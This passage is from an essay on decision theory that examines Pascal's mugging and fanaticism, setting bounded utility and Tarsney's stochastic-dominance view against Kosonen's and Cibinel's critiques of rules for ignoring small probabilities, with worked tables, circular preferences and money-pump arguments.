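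The probability needed to justify a sacrifice therefore depends on how large the sacrifice is. This answers the complaint that a threshold low enough to justify wearing a seatbelt also allows terrible gambles. Unlike the leverage penalty, a floor on utility also stops the mugger who adjusts the size of his threat to the agent's own probability, because if that probability is low enough, no harm can be bad enough to make up for it.

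Russell notes that bounded utility also satisfies stochastic dominance and the principle about learning that fanaticism violates. It can satisfy separability if the agent adds a bounded utility for nearby matters to a separate bounded utility for distant ones. But then a gain in one place cannot always make up for a loss in the other, even if the total number of happy lives is the same. If the agent instead applies a single bound to the total, distant lives affect its choices.

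### Lollipops, headaches and the distant past

The trouble with a ceiling is that enormous gains near it count for less than trivial gains far below it. Beckstead and Thomas describe a coin toss in which heads brings 10¹⁰ years of happy life and tails brings an hour of misery. If 10¹⁰ years is close enough to the ceiling, an agent with that ceiling will refuse one extra second of misery on tails in return for 10⁸⁰ happy years on heads. An agent with a low probability threshold would choose sensibly here, because the odds are fifty-fifty.

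The agent may also pursue trivial goods that it is very unlikely to receive. Suppose it will almost certainly receive 10¹⁰ happy years, but has a 1-in-10¹⁵ chance of receiving none. It can either increase the likely reward to 10⁸⁰ years or arrange to get a lollipop if it receives no happy years. If the lollipop is worth one happy minute and each additional 100 million years still halves the distance to the ceiling, the agent chooses the lollipop.

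A floor leads to a similar problem with suffering. If heads already brings 10¹⁰ years of misery, the agent would rather let the misery grow to 10⁸⁰ years than have a headache if the coin lands tails. This seems even harder to accept because, as Beckstead and Thomas observe, additional years of suffering do not seem to become less bad.

A ceiling on the world's total value also makes present choices depend on the past. Beckstead and Thomas imagine a utopia whose historians believe that life has long been wonderful but cannot quite rule out a conspiracy to hide a terrible past. One policy would help everyone alive if the official history is true, and another would help only a few people if the conspiracy theory is true. An agent who accepts the ceiling may choose to help the few, because if the official history is true, the world is already so near the ceiling that helping everyone adds almost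 nothing.

The ceiling can also make an agent prefer an option that is worse for some people and better for no one. Suppose two cities of a million people each are in danger, and each million lives saved halves the distance from zero utility to a ceiling of 1. One plan saves both cities if a coin lands heads and neither if it lands tails, so its expected utility is half of 0.75, or 0.375. Another plan saves one city on heads and the other on tails, which gives a utility of 0.5 either way. Everyone has a 50 per cent chance of rescue under both plans, so excluding one person from the second plan makes it worse for that person and better for no one. The agent would still prefer it. It would do so even if the second plan abandoned 300,000 people in each city, because the plan's utility would be about 0.384, still above 0.375.

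Avoiding the risk of losing everybody could justify a slight preference for the second plan, but it hardly justifies abandoning 600,000 people who would otherwise have an even chance. An agent could avoid this result by putting a separate ceiling on each person's utility and adding the utilities up. But the total would then have no ceiling as the number of people grew, so a mugger could succeed by threatening more of them.

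### Requiring only stochastic dominance

Tarsney (2019), in *Exceeding Expectations*, proposes that a rational agent may choose any option that no other option stochastically dominates. When a sure gain and a long shot are considered on their own, neither dominates, because the sure gain gives a better chance of at least a modest result and the long shot gives a better chance of an enormous one. This weak requirement therefore permits Pascal either to keep his wallet or to hand it over.

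On its own, the rule seems far too permissive, because it would allow an agent to prefer a 51 per cent chance of saving 10 people to a 50 per cent chance of saving 1,000. Sempere (2022), in *Infinite Ethics 101*, would use it only as a backup for when expected values fail.

Tarsney replies that agents who care about the total value in the world are very unsure what that total is, and that this uncertainty makes many more options dominant. For example, a gamble might be equally likely to save two lives or cause one death. If it succeeds, the world reaches any total it would otherwise have missed by two lives or fewer. If it fails, the world misses any total it would otherwise have reached with less than one life to spare. The range in which the gamble helps is twice as wide as the range in which it does harm. If the probabilities of nearby totals are similar enough, the gamble improves the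 chance of reaching every total, so it dominates doing nothing.

The result needs several conditions:

- The value of the rest of the world must be independent of the agent's choice and of how the chosen option turns out.
- The values of the option and of the rest of the world must add together.
- The probabilities of extreme totals must not fall too steeply. An exponential decline is gradual enough, but the tails of a normal distribution are too thin.
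- The uncertainty must be wide compared with the stakes.

Tarsney thinks that agents that care about total value should usually meet these conditions, because nobody knows how large the universe is or how many beings live in it. Even a small credence in a heavy-tailed distribution gives the agent's overall uncertainty heavy tails. The independence condition is less secure, because an agent that is unsure how much a certain kind of mind matters will be unsure about the value of both its option and the rest of the world for the same reason.

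Tarsney works out an example in which the agent is 95 per cent sure that the background value lies within 500 lives of its average. Each gamble carries a 50 per cent chance of causing one death:

| Possible benefit | Chance needed for positive expected value | Chance needed to dominate doing nothing |
|---|---|---|
| 2 lives saved | 25% | About 25.2% |
| 2,000 lives saved | 0.025% | About 0.30% |

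The two requirements are almost the same for the ordinary gamble, but for the long shot, the chance of success must be about twelve times higher before the agent has to accept it.

With wider uncertainty, the agent has to accept gambles with a lower chance of success. If the middle half of the agent's probability distribution spans about a billion lives, saving one person for sure remains permissible when the alternative has less than roughly a one-in-a-billion chance of success, even if success would create 10⁵² lives. The cut-off comes from the agent's uncertainty and rises with the size of the sure gain, so it isn't an arbitrary threshold. For a sure gain of 1,000 lives, it would be about one in a million. Tarsney applies the cut-off to the total probability of success, so it doesn't matter how finely the agent divides the possible outcomes.

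Stochastic dominance is disputed when some outcomes are incomparable. In Russell's example, a person cannot rank a hike against a show, even if a free sticker is added to one of them. One option gives the hike and a sticker if a coin lands heads, and the show if it lands tails. The other gives the show on heads and the hike on tails. The option with the sticker is stochastically dominant, but its outcome is not better than the other option's on either heads or tails. Francis and Gustafsson (2025), in *Stochastic Dominance for Incomplete Preferences*, defend choosing the sticker. They appeal to transitivity, a version of the independence axiom, and the assumption that stochastic reasoning is sound at least where all outcomes are comparable.

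Tarsney's *Against anti-fanaticism* (2025) opposes the view that a rational agent must refuse long shots with enormous prizes. But he has also written *A Dominance Argument Against Incompleteness* with Harvey Lederman and Dean Spears. If the ranking of options must be complete, a theory that leaves so many pairs of options unranked is harder to defend.

The more uncertain Pascal is about the rest of the world, the less the theory protects him. Suppose he cares about the total number of happy days, a life contains about 25,000 of them, and his probability distribution over the total has exponential tails. If the middle half of that distribution spans a billion lives, he may refuse Bostrom's mugger, who has a 1 in 10¹⁶ chance of keeping his promise. If it spans ten trillion lives, the probability below which he may refuse drops to less than 1 in 10¹⁷, and he has to hand over his wallet. Tarsney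 considers a billion lives conservative and accepts that stochastic dominance may require some gambles that look fanatical. He would regard this as a discovery about what rationality requires, since he finds the case for stochastic dominance much stronger than intuitions about long shots.

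## Can the rule for ignoring small probabilities be stated consistently?

Every alternative to a threshold has drawbacks, so a defender of probability discounting could reasonably accept a somewhat arbitrary threshold for the sake of a simple rule. However, the rule stops being simple when it is stated exactly. Monton admitted that he did not yet have a "perfectly rational, reasonable decision theory". Kosonen looks for one in her thesis by trying several exact versions of the rule, most of which repair a fault in an earlier one. She checks whether an agent that follows each version ever prefers a plainly worse option or has preferences that run in a circle.

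### When every outcome is improbable

The probability of an outcome depends on how finely one describes it. Suppose a coin flip decides whether an agent wins $100, and someone then flips the coin fifty more times for fun. There are 2⁵¹ possible sequences of flips, each with a probability below Monton's threshold of about 1 in 2 quadrillion. If each sequence counts as a separate outcome, the agent will ignore everything that could happen, including the win.

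Kosonen considers grouping outcomes by utility, so that two outcomes count as different only if the agent prefers one to the other. The agent does not care about the extra fifty flips, so only two outcomes remain, winning and not winning, each with probability 1/2. Grouping also gives the intended result for Pascal's mugger, since the chance of an outcome as good as a thousand quadrillion happy days is still tiny. The philosopher John Broome proposed a similar principle, under which outcomes differ only if they differ in a way that makes it rational to prefer one.

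But grouping doesn't help when the improbable outcomes differ in value. In Pruss's game with many equally likely prizes, each prize is a different number of dollars, from −1 up to some very large number, so no single amount is probable enough to count.

The agent could lower its threshold until some of the amounts count. Kosonen gives a case where this fails. Someone throws an ideally shaped dart at a board on which every point yields a different utility. The chance of hitting any particular point is zero, so no threshold above zero is low enough. She adds that one might reply that such cases are rare in practice.

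*Some thoughts on fanaticism* proposes pooling neighbouring points until each group is probable enough to count. This seems right for a dartboard on which neighbouring points have similar utilities, but the agent also needs a way to value a group whose members differ greatly. In the St Petersburg game, the probability of lasting 14 flips or more is 1 in 8,192, which is above Buffon's threshold of 1 in 10,000. The average prize in that group is infinite, so an agent that uses averages still assigns the whole game infinite value. If it instead treats every prize in the group as equal to the smallest one, the whole game is worth $15.

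### Leaving out improbable outcomes

Kosonen's simplest version, naive discounting, removes every outcome whose probability is below the threshold and scales up the other probabilities so that they sum to 1. The agent then maximises expected utility.

An agent that does this cannot distinguish a tiny chance of a prize from no chance. Kosonen compares two options. The first pays $1 million with a probability below the threshold and otherwise pays nothing, while the second always pays nothing. Under Buffon's threshold, the chance of the prize could be 1 in 20,000, which would give the first option an expected value of $50. Once the agent ignores that chance, the two options look identical, so it has no reason to take the first even when it is free.

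Naive discounting therefore violates statewise dominance, the principle that one option is better than another if it turns out at least as well in every possible state of the world and better in at least one. Preferring the dominated option, or even being indifferent between the two, seems hard to justify, because the dominated option can only turn out the same or worse.

A natural fix is to let the small probabilities break ties. Under lexical discounting, the agent first ranks options as naive discounting does, and if two tie, it compares their ordinary expected utilities. It will take the free chance of $1 million. It will also reduce a negligible risk when it gives up nothing by doing so, which answers one of Barrington's complaints about ignoring improbable states.

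Kosonen shows that lexical discounting still fails in another case. For simplicity she uses an unrealistically high threshold of 3 per cent and treats each dollar as one unit of utility. The columns of the table show four possible states with their probabilities:

| Option | 49% | 1% | 1% | 49% | Value after discounting |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | $10 | $10 | $100 | $0 | 5.05 |
| B | $10 | $100 | $100 | $0 | 5.00 |

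B is the same as A except that it pays $100 instead of $10 in one state, so B is clearly better. With A, the agent ignores a 1 per cent chance of $100. The $10 prize has a 50 per cent chance out of the remaining 99 per cent, so A is worth 0.50/0.99 × $10, or about $5.05. With B, the agent ignores a 2 per cent chance of $100. The $10 prize has a 49 per cent chance out of the remaining 98 per cent, so B is worth exactly $5, less than A.

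The agent chooses A without using the tie-break. Raising a prize from $10 to $100 made the option look worse because it moved 1 per cent of the probability from a prize the agent counts to one it ignores. The result would be the same if the larger prize were a billion dollars.

Beckstead and Thomas point out that tie-breaking also brings back some of the trouble with fanaticism, because when two options tie, enormous prizes with tiny probabilities can again determine the choice. Kosonen mentions that several thresholds might help, with each band of probabilities taking priority over the band below it.

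### Monton's reply and the dominance filter

Kosonen reports Monton's view that violating statewise dominance should not count against probability discounting, because expected utility theory violates it too. Suppose an agent wins $1 million if a dart hits one exact point on the board and otherwise wins nothing. This gamble is better than a guarantee of nothing, since the dart could hit that point. But the probability of a hit is zero, so both options have an expected utility of zero, and an agent who maximises expected utility is indifferent between them.

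Kosonen agrees that expected utility theory can avoid this only by giving up continuity, one of its axioms. If the agent prefers the dart prize to nothing and a sure dollar to the dart prize, continuity requires the dart prize to be better than some gamble that gives a positive chance of the dollar and otherwise nothing. But every such gamble is better than the dart prize, which offers a million dollars with probability zero.

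Monton's comparison is fair but incomplete. Expected utility theory breaks the principle only in states with zero probability, and then it ranks the options as equal. Naive discounting ignores a real 1-in-20,000 chance. Lexical discounting even ranks the worse option above the better one, which expected utility theory never does when the expected utilities are finite.

Monton also proposed supplementing the rule with dominance reasoning. An agent could discard every option that another option dominates, then apply its threshold to the rest. Kosonen considers such a filter, using both statewise and stochastic dominance. She thinks it seems ad hoc, but says some people may accept the extra complexity because it fits their intuitions better.

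The filter causes a further problem when the agent uses it with lexical discounting. Suppose there is a third option, D, which pays $5.02 for sure. The agent prefers A to D, because 5.05 is more than 5.02, and D to B, because 5.02 is more than 5. But the filter makes it prefer B to A, so its preferences run in a circle. If all three options are available, the agent discards A and chooses D, but if someone withdraws B, which it was not going to choose, it switches to A.

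The rule could also be restricted to gambles with infinitely many possible outcomes, an option that Kosonen notes Nicholas Smith leaves open. This would avoid all the dominance failures described so far except those that involve a dart, but the rule would not help against Pascal's mugger, whose offer has only two possible outcomes.

### Leaving out improbable states

Lexical discounting fails because the agent ignores different states for different options. State discounting is meant to avoid this by removing improbable states of the world instead of improbable outcomes. This can give a different result, because an improbable state may lead to an outcome that is likely overall. In the table above, A has a 50 per cent chance of paying $10, but one of the states in which it pays $10 has a probability of only 1 per cent.

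An agent that compares A and B in this way ignores both 1 per cent states. A and B have the same value in the other two, so they tie, and the tie-break selects B because its ordinary expected value is 6.9, compared with 6 for A.

State discounting also fits the idea that an agent may ignore very small changes in probability. For example, a donation might lower a 10 per cent risk of disaster by one part in a quadrillion. The disaster is not improbable, but the states in which the donation prevents it are, so a donor could ignore them. But Barrington observes that an agent who excludes a state will refuse every bet on it. With Buffon's threshold, the agent would not stake a cent on an event with a 1-in-20,000 chance, even for a prize of a trillion dollars.

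States, like outcomes, can be divided so finely that all of them fall below the threshold. Kosonen again groups them by utility, so two states count as one if every option under comparison does equally well in both. But the grouping then depends on which options the agent is comparing, and this can lead to a circle. She gives an example with a random number between 1 and 100 and a threshold of 2 per cent:

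| Option | Number 1 | Number 2 | Numbers 3 to 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | $1,000 | $1,000 | $0 |
| B | $10 | $10 | $10 |
| C | $1,000 | $1 | $1 |

The agent makes three comparisons:

- A is better than B. Numbers 1 and 2 give the same results, so they form a single state with a probability of 2 per cent, which is just enough to count. A is therefore worth $20 and B is worth $10.
- B is better than C. The only state in which C pays $1,000 has a probability of 1 per cent, so the agent ignores it and compares B's $10 with C's $1.
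- C is better than A. Both options pay $1,000 on number 1, but only A does so on number 2. These are now separate states, each with a probability of 1 per cent. The agent ignores both and compares C's $1 with A's nothing.

If the agent always compares options two at a time (Kosonen calls this pairwise state discounting), it has no best choice when all three are available. It could instead divide up the states once, considering all the available options together. Numbers 1 and 2 then form separate states, the agent ignores both, and it chooses B. But if C becomes unavailable, the agent switches to A. It ranked C below B even when C was available, so the availability of an option it would not choose determines whether it prefers A or B.

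Filtering out dominated options would not remove this circle, because none of the three options dominates another. B and C each have a better chance than A of paying at least $1, but A has the best chance of paying $1,000. C has a 1 per cent chance of paying $1,000 and B has none, but B has a better chance than C of paying at least $10.

A third variant, baseline state discounting, compares each option separately with the result of doing nothing. Each option's value then does not depend on the other options, so the preferences cannot form a circle. But the agent again ignores different states for different options. In the case with a 3 per cent threshold, the agent values A at 5.05 and B at 5, as under lexical discounting.

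The other two variants can also lead an agent to prefer a stochastically dominated option. Suppose A pays $10 if a coin lands heads (50 per cent) and $100 if it lands on its edge (1 per cent). B pays the same prizes for another coin, which has a 49 per cent chance of heads and a 2 per cent chance of landing on its edge. The chances of each prize are the same as in the four-state table, so B stochastically dominates A. But every state in which either coin lands on its edge has a probability below 3 per cent. When the agent leaves those states out, A has a slightly better chance of paying $10, so the agent prefers A. It would have preferred B if a single random number had determined both results, so whether it chooses the better option depends on whether the prizes are decided by one random device or two.

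### Counting down from the best outcomes

The more promising versions of the rule use the chance of doing at least as well as a given outcome, not the chance of that exact outcome. Every amount in Pruss's game is improbable, but the player has a good chance of winning at least half the largest amount. Dividing the outcomes more finely does not change this chance, so these versions avoid the individuation problem, and they can even handle the dartboard case.

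In stochastic discounting, the agent starts from zero and climbs through the possible levels of utility. Call them u₁, u₂, u₃ and so on, from lowest to highest. The value of an option with only positive outcomes is

u₁ × P(at least u₁) + (u₂ − u₁) × P(at least u₂) + (u₃ − u₂) × P(at least u₃) + …

where P stands for probability. The agent stops before the first level that it has less than the threshold probability of reaching. If it never stopped, the sum would equal the ordinary expected utility. Stopping has the same effect as replacing every higher utility with the highest one that counts. The agent treats losses in the same way, working down from zero, and adds the two totals.

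Under Buffon's threshold, the agent counts St Petersburg prizes up to $16,384, because the chance of winning at least that much is 1 in 8,192. The chance of winning at least twice as much is 1 in 16,384, which is below the threshold. The game is therefore worth $15, the same as when the agent pooled the longest games and valued them at their smallest prize.

Stochastic discounting also gives the right answer about A and B when the threshold is 3 per cent. Both options have a 51 per cent chance of paying at least $10, and neither option's chance of paying $100 is large enough to count. Each is worth 0.51 × 10, or 5.1, so the tie-break favours B.

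In tail discounting, which Kosonen takes from Beckstead and Thomas, the agent orders the possible outcomes from worst to best, removes probability equal to the threshold from each end, and calculates the expected utility of the rest. With a threshold of 3 per cent, A's top tail contains the 1 per cent chance of $100 and 2 percentage points of the chance of $10. Its bottom tail contains 3 percentage points of the chance of nothing. The remaining 94 per cent includes a 48 per cent chance of $10, so A is worth about 5.11 (10 × 48/94). B's top tail contains the 2 per cent chance of $100 and 1 percentage point of the chance of $10, so B has the same value as A, and the tie-break again favours B.

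Tail discounting gets such cases right because an option that stochastically dominates another has an outcome at least as good at every percentile, so its average over the middle percentiles cannot be lower. If the averages are equal, the tie-break favours the dominant option as long as both expected utilities are finite.

When expected utilities are infinite, the tie-break can fail. Suppose two St Petersburg games are identical except that one pays double if the game lasts exactly thirty flips. Buffon's threshold excludes that prize in both games, so they tie. Both also have infinite expected utility, so the agent remains indifferent although one game is plainly better. A dominance filter would settle the tie without reversing any other judgement that the agent makes under tail discounting.

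Pruss proposes a method in between. He takes half the threshold probability from each end of the distribution and replaces the extreme utilities there with the cut-off values, instead of removing them. An agent using his method will pay about half the largest prize to play his game, which is what the game is worth on average. His proposal has no tie-break, so it still ignores a small enough chance of $1 million, but adding a tie-break would be easy.

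### Where to put zero

Stochastic discounting needs a zero point from which to count gains and losses. In the version that Kosonen calls absolutist, zero is a neutral level of total utility. In the baseline version, it is whatever would happen if the agent did nothing.

Suppose the threshold is 2 per cent, and the agent can either take $1 for sure or accept a gamble that costs it $1,000 with a probability of 1 per cent and otherwise pays $10. If the agent starts with no money, both versions ignore the loss. The gamble is worth $9.90, so the agent accepts it. If the agent already has $2,000, the baseline version gives the same advice. In the absolutist version, the agent now looks at how much money it will have in the end, and it will have at least $1,000 whatever happens:

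- Gamble: 1,000 + 0.99 × (2,010 − 1,000) = 1,999.90
- Sure dollar: 2,001

The agent therefore refuses the gamble because of a 1 per cent chance it would have ignored when it was poorer. This is strange, since it can now afford the loss much more easily.

The same feature makes the absolutist version a weak defence against the mugger. Suppose Pascal thinks he has a reasonable chance of going to heaven, which would be at least as good as the prize the mugger offers. The prize is then too likely for him to ignore, even though the mugger is almost certainly lying. Tail discounting has this problem too. An altruist who counts the value of the past can also stop ignoring a small chance of a great loss after learning that history went better than historians thought. This is because the world's total value would then stay positive even after the loss.

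The baseline version avoids these results and seems closer to what a defender of the rule wants, because it ignores anything the agent has only a negligible chance of changing. But Kosonen notes that this version must sometimes violate stochastic dominance. This follows from Wilkinson's argument that anyone who rejects fanaticism must either let distant lives affect the choice or violate stochastic dominance.

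A variation on Russell's example of the 40 per cent gamble shows how. A wheel has 100 equally likely stops, and the threshold is again 2 per cent. The agent can save one person for sure or take a gamble that saves 101 people if the wheel lands on stop 1 and nobody otherwise. The wheel also determines how many people survive in a distant galaxy, from none on stop 1 to 99 on stop 100:

| People saved | Stop 1 | Stop 2 | Stop 3 | … | Stop 100 |
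|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| In the distant galaxy | 0 | 1 | 2 | … | 99 |
| Total with the safe option | 1 | 2 | 3 | … | 100 |
| Total with the gamble | 101 | 1 | 2 | … | 99 |

Totals of 1 to 99 survivors each have a 1 per cent chance under both options. The only difference is that the gamble replaces a 1 per cent chance of 100 survivors with a 1 per cent chance of 101, so it stochastically dominates the safe option. Yet under baseline stochastic discounting the agent ignores the 1 per cent chance of saving 101 people and chooses the safe option. A defender might well accept this, since they wanted this verdict when the distant galaxy was not mentioned. But they can no longer claim that the baseline version never prefers a dominated option.

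Absolutist stochastic discounting and tail discounting therefore do better on dominance, while the baseline version does better at ignoring what the agent can hardly affect. All three violate independence, which exposes the agent to a money pump. Kosonen thinks this makes them less plausible as theories of rational choice, though she discusses one possible way for the agent to avoid the loss.

### Cibinel's dilemma

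In *A dilemma for Nicolausian discounting*, Cibinel (2023) argues that a more carefully chosen formula would not remove these difficulties. He starts from lotteries in which every outcome is improbable but none seems negligible. A defender of the rule needs a procedure for distinguishing these lotteries from cases in which the agent should ignore improbable outcomes. Cibinel argues that any such procedure will either recommend choices as fanatical as those of orthodox decision theory or give the agent circular preferences.

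Tail discounting is one of his targets, and it is easy to see how it can lead to fanatical choices. Suppose the threshold is 2 per cent and the agent has two options:

- The safer option gives a 2 per cent chance of a quadrillion happy years, and otherwise a million happy years.
- The riskier option gives a 2.0000001 per cent chance of a quadrillion happy years, and otherwise immediate death.

Cutting off the top 2 per cent removes the safer option's chance of a quadrillion years, leaving it worth a million years. For the riskier option, the cut leaves a one-in-a-billion chance of a quadrillion years. After the agent rescales the remaining 96 per cent, this is worth about 1.04 million years, so the agent chooses the riskier option. It gives up a 98 per cent chance of a million happy years for an extra one-in-a-billion chance of the larger prize. An ordinary expected value maximiser would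 do the same. With a larger prize, an even smaller difference in probability would lead to the same choice.

A threshold on total probability cannot prevent this, because both options give the prize a probability of at least 2 per cent. The agent would have to ignore the small difference between the two probabilities. Pairwise state discounting allows this, provided that the same random draw determines both results. The riskier option then does better only in a state with a probability of one in a billion, so the agent ignores that state and takes the million years. But pairwise state discounting also produced the circle among the $1,000, $10 and $1 gambles, so a defender who uses it to avoid the fanatical choice has to accept circular preferences.

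A defender could let the threshold vary with the context, using a low one for lotteries with many improbable outcomes and a higher one for muggers. Cibinel argues that the agent will still make fanatical choices or have cyclic preferences. If the threshold depends on which two options the agent is comparing, for example, each comparison may follow a different rule, and the resulting preferences may not fit into a single order. Cibinel concludes that, without a general framework to support the rule, one must either accept the costs of fanaticism or question whether a theory of rational choice is possible at all.

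This conclusion seems too pessimistic if a defender only wants to avoid giving up a sure good for a tiny chance of a great one. Tail discounting avoids that trade without circular preferences, at least when the prize is otherwise out of reach. The defender would have to accept choosing a one-in-a-billion improvement in the agent's chances over a million happy years, and explain why this is less objectionable than paying the mugger. That is difficult, because the improvement is tiny in both cases and the mugger asks only for a wallet.

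Later papers that cite Cibinel also challenge the rule. In *Probability discounting and money pumps* (2024), Kosonen again concluded that the money pump for independence undermines the case for ignoring small probabilities. Tarsney's *Against anti-fanaticism* reaches a broader result that does not depend on how the threshold is formulated. He argues that nobody can satisfy the intuitions against fanaticism in full generality while also accepting that preferences never run in a circle, that a minimal dominance principle holds, and that any outcome can be made better or worse. A defender could deny that every outcome can be improved, but then there would be a best possible outcome, and the mugger could not always promise more.

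## What happens over several choices and several agents

An agent that ignores small probabilities can choose sensibly each time and still do badly over its life, because many negligible risks can add up to a serious one. A group can have the same problem when each member ignores the small effect of their own choice.

### Small risks taken many times

The philosopher Yoaav Isaacs raised this problem against Nicholas Smith in 2016. Suppose each press of a button pays $1 but has a 1-in-20,000 chance of killing whoever presses it. An agent with Buffon's threshold of 1 in 10,000 ignores the danger and presses. If it survives, its situation is the same as before, so it presses again. After 100,000 presses it would have $100,000, but its chance of surviving that many is less than 1 per cent.

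Kosonen reports that Smith and Monton gave the same reply. The agent should judge relevantly similar choices together and should not ignore an outcome if its total probability across those choices is above the threshold. This deals with the button, and also with the driver who decides before each short trip that the risk is too small to justify wearing a seatbelt. If he drives 50 miles a day for fifty years, at one death per million 500-mile drives, his lifetime risk is about 1 in 550, which is above even Buffon's threshold.

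The reply assumes that the agent can commit itself to future choices. Two presses of the button together carry a risk just under 1 in 10,000, so the agent could plan to press twice and stop. But once it has survived two presses, a third carries the same 1-in-20,000 risk as the first. If the agent considers only the future, it will press again. To stop, it has to count risks it has already survived, or keep to the plan only because it made the plan.

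Deciding which choices to group together is also hard. If the agent groups together all the risks it will ever run, almost none of them remain negligible. Even grouping a week's risks can cause problems. Bostrom's Pascal gives his mugger a 1-in-10¹⁶ chance of being honest, which is a fifth of Monton's threshold. If he expects to meet one such mugger a day for a week, and their chances of being honest are independent, the chance that at least one is honest exceeds the threshold, so he can no longer ignore them. A defender of the threshold could reply that the chances are not independent, since all the muggers are lying if magic does not exist. That is plausible for magic, but some other long shots will be independent.

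Judging choices together can also make an outcome less probable. In a case that Kosonen calls "Discounter's Ruin", the agent ignores probabilities below a threshold of just under 1 per cent. It first accepts a 1 per cent chance of $10, with a loss of one cent otherwise. If it wins, it can exchange the $10 for a 1 per cent chance of $10,000, with a loss of $10 otherwise. The next exchange offers a 1 per cent chance of $10 million, and so on. Each offer looks good on its own, so an agent that judges them one at a time accepts them all. By the fifth offer the prize is $10 trillion, but the chance of winning it was only 1 in 10 billion at the start, far below the threshold.

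### How mixing gambles reverses a preference

Kosonen's main objection is a case where judging choices together does not help. She again uses an unrealistically high threshold, here 2 per cent. Suppose someone offers the agent a coin toss that pays $1 on heads and costs $1 million on tails. The agent would much rather have nothing, so it refuses.

Now suppose the agent can choose between two tickets. Each pays $1 with a probability of 98 per cent. In the remaining 2 per cent of cases, ticket A pays nothing and ticket B leads to the coin toss:

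| Ticket | 98% | 1% | 1% | Value after discounting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | $1 | $0 | $0 | 0.98 |
| B | $1 | $1 | −$1,000,000 | 0.99 |

The values are calculated using stochastic discounting, under which the agent ignores any level of gain or loss that it is too unlikely to reach. The million-dollar loss now has a probability of only 1 per cent, so the agent ignores it and prefers B. Tail discounting, which cuts off both ends of the distribution, gives the same ranking if the threshold is 1 per cent.

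This violates independence, one of the four conditions behind expected utility theory. The agent prefers nothing to the coin toss, but it prefers a 2 per cent chance of the coin toss to a 2 per cent chance of nothing. The preference also depends on what happens in the other 98 per cent of cases. If both tickets cost $1 million in those cases instead of paying $1, the agent prefers A again, because a $1 million loss is now far too likely to ignore and is more likely with B (99 per cent) than with A (98 per cent).

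The agent chooses B however large the loss is, and the coin need not be fair. B could carry a 1.99 per cent chance of ruin and a 98.01 per cent chance of $1. The toss would then end in ruin 99.5 per cent of the time, and the agent would still choose B for the extra hundredth of a percentage point in the chance of $1.

Pruss (2023) similarly objects that, on the view he criticises, an agent ought to refuse a terrible deal but accept a tiny probability of that same deal. He allows that gradually reducing the weight of small probabilities might solve some of the view's other problems, but it does not solve this one as long as the agent completely neglects probabilities below some point and gives some weight to those above it.

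### The money pump

An exploiter can use these preferences to take money from the agent. The scheme, which Kosonen adapts from the philosopher Johan Gustafsson, has two choices with a chance event between them. The agent starts with ticket B and knows the whole scheme in advance.

1. At the first choice, the exploiter offers to replace B with an otherwise identical ticket that pays half a cent less in every case. If the agent accepts, it has no more choices to make.
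2. If the agent refuses, a chance event decides whether the coin toss takes place. With a probability of 98 per cent it does not, and the agent receives $1.
3. If the toss is going to take place, the exploiter offers to cancel it for free, which would leave the agent with nothing. This is the second choice.

The agent reasons by backward induction, which means that it works out what it would do at the last choice and uses that prediction to make the earlier one. At the second choice it would cancel the toss. Refusing the first offer therefore amounts to swapping B for A:

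| Plan | If the toss is due (2%) | Otherwise (98%) | Value after discounting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refuse both offers | Coin toss | $1 | 0.99 |
| Accept the first offer | Coin toss, less half a cent | $1, less half a cent | About 0.985 |
| Refuse the first offer, then cancel the toss | Nothing | $1 | 0.98 |

The agent would like to refuse both offers, but it knows that it would accept the second. It therefore pays the half cent to give up a later choice, the chance to escape a coin toss that it would have dreaded. If it had refused both offers, it would have been half a cent better off however the chance events turned out.

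Half a cent is a trivial sum, and a lower threshold would make it even smaller in this version. But Kosonen also describes a version with only good outcomes, in which the loss can be large at any threshold. Suppose the agent uses Monton's threshold and has a 99 per cent chance of winning $1 million. If it wins, someone will offer to exchange the million for a 1-in-1.99-quadrillion chance of a prize so large that the agent would accept. Before the agent knows whether it has won, its chance of that prize is only about 1 in 2.01 quadrillion, which is below the threshold. It therefore ignores the prize and expects to give up a 99 per cent chance of $1 million for nothing. If its utility is proportional to money, it would pay hundreds of thousands of dollars to prevent the offer.

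A related scheme exploits the cut-off. With Buffon's threshold, a 1-in-10,000 chance of $100 million counts and is worth $10,000, while a 1-in-10,001 chance counts for nothing. The agent would pay thousands of dollars to move from the lower chance to the higher one, although the improvement is worth only about $1 in ordinary expected value. Kosonen finds this less worrying than the pump with the two tickets, because the agent at least gets something for its money. Discounting probabilities just above the threshold would reduce what the agent would pay, but the exploiter could make up for that by offering a larger prize.

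### Ways out of the pump

An agent could avoid the loss through myopic choice, which means taking whatever looks best now without considering what it will do later. It would then refuse to pay half a cent for a worse version of B. However, the exploiter can reverse the scheme. The agent starts with A and pays half a cent for B, and if the toss is due, it accepts the offer to cancel. It then has what A would have given it, less half a cent. Myopic choice is also a poor policy because an agent in a bad position would refuse to pass through a terrible one, even if it knew that an excellent one came next.

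Resolute choice is more promising. A resolute agent keeps to its plan as long as nothing unexpected happens. Refusing both offers carries a total risk of only 1 per cent of losing $1 million, which the agent ignores, so it plans to refuse both and then does so. Smith and Monton relied on much the same commitment in their reply to Isaacs.

When the toss is about to take place, a resolute agent must go through with an even chance of losing $1 million for the sake of a possible dollar, even though it could walk away for free. Defenders of resolute choice accept that keeping to a plan can require choices that would be foolish on their own. Kosonen thinks this one is too foolish for any plan to justify, particularly since the case can be changed to make the loss as large as one likes and almost certain. The version with only good outcomes is easier for a resolute agent, because it has to keep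 a sure million dollars instead of exchanging it for an absurd long shot, and most people would approve of that.

Kosonen adds that the agent makes a strange choice even if it is not resolute. If it could lock in its answer to the second offer at the start, before knowing whether the toss is due, it would lock in a refusal. It would thereby commit itself to the coin toss and give up the chance to wait for free information.

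She mentions the reply that locking in the toss is the same as choosing B over A, so anyone who calls it irrational is assuming the point in dispute. The reply has some force, because when the agent locks in its answer, the chance of disaster is always below its threshold, whatever numbers the exploiter picks. With a realistic threshold, the agent would be committing itself to a terrible gamble only in circumstances that will almost certainly never arise. But an agent that does end up in those circumstances still has to explain why it will not walk away.

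Kosonen considers three other policies:

- **Self-regulation** comes from the philosopher Arif Ahmed. The agent avoids any option that could lead it, through choices it would find acceptable, to a result it would reject if it could choose directly among all the results. Kosonen applies this to plans. The agent's favourite plan is to refuse both offers. Paying leads to a worse plan, but so does refusing to pay, since the agent would then cancel the toss. The policy therefore gives no advice.
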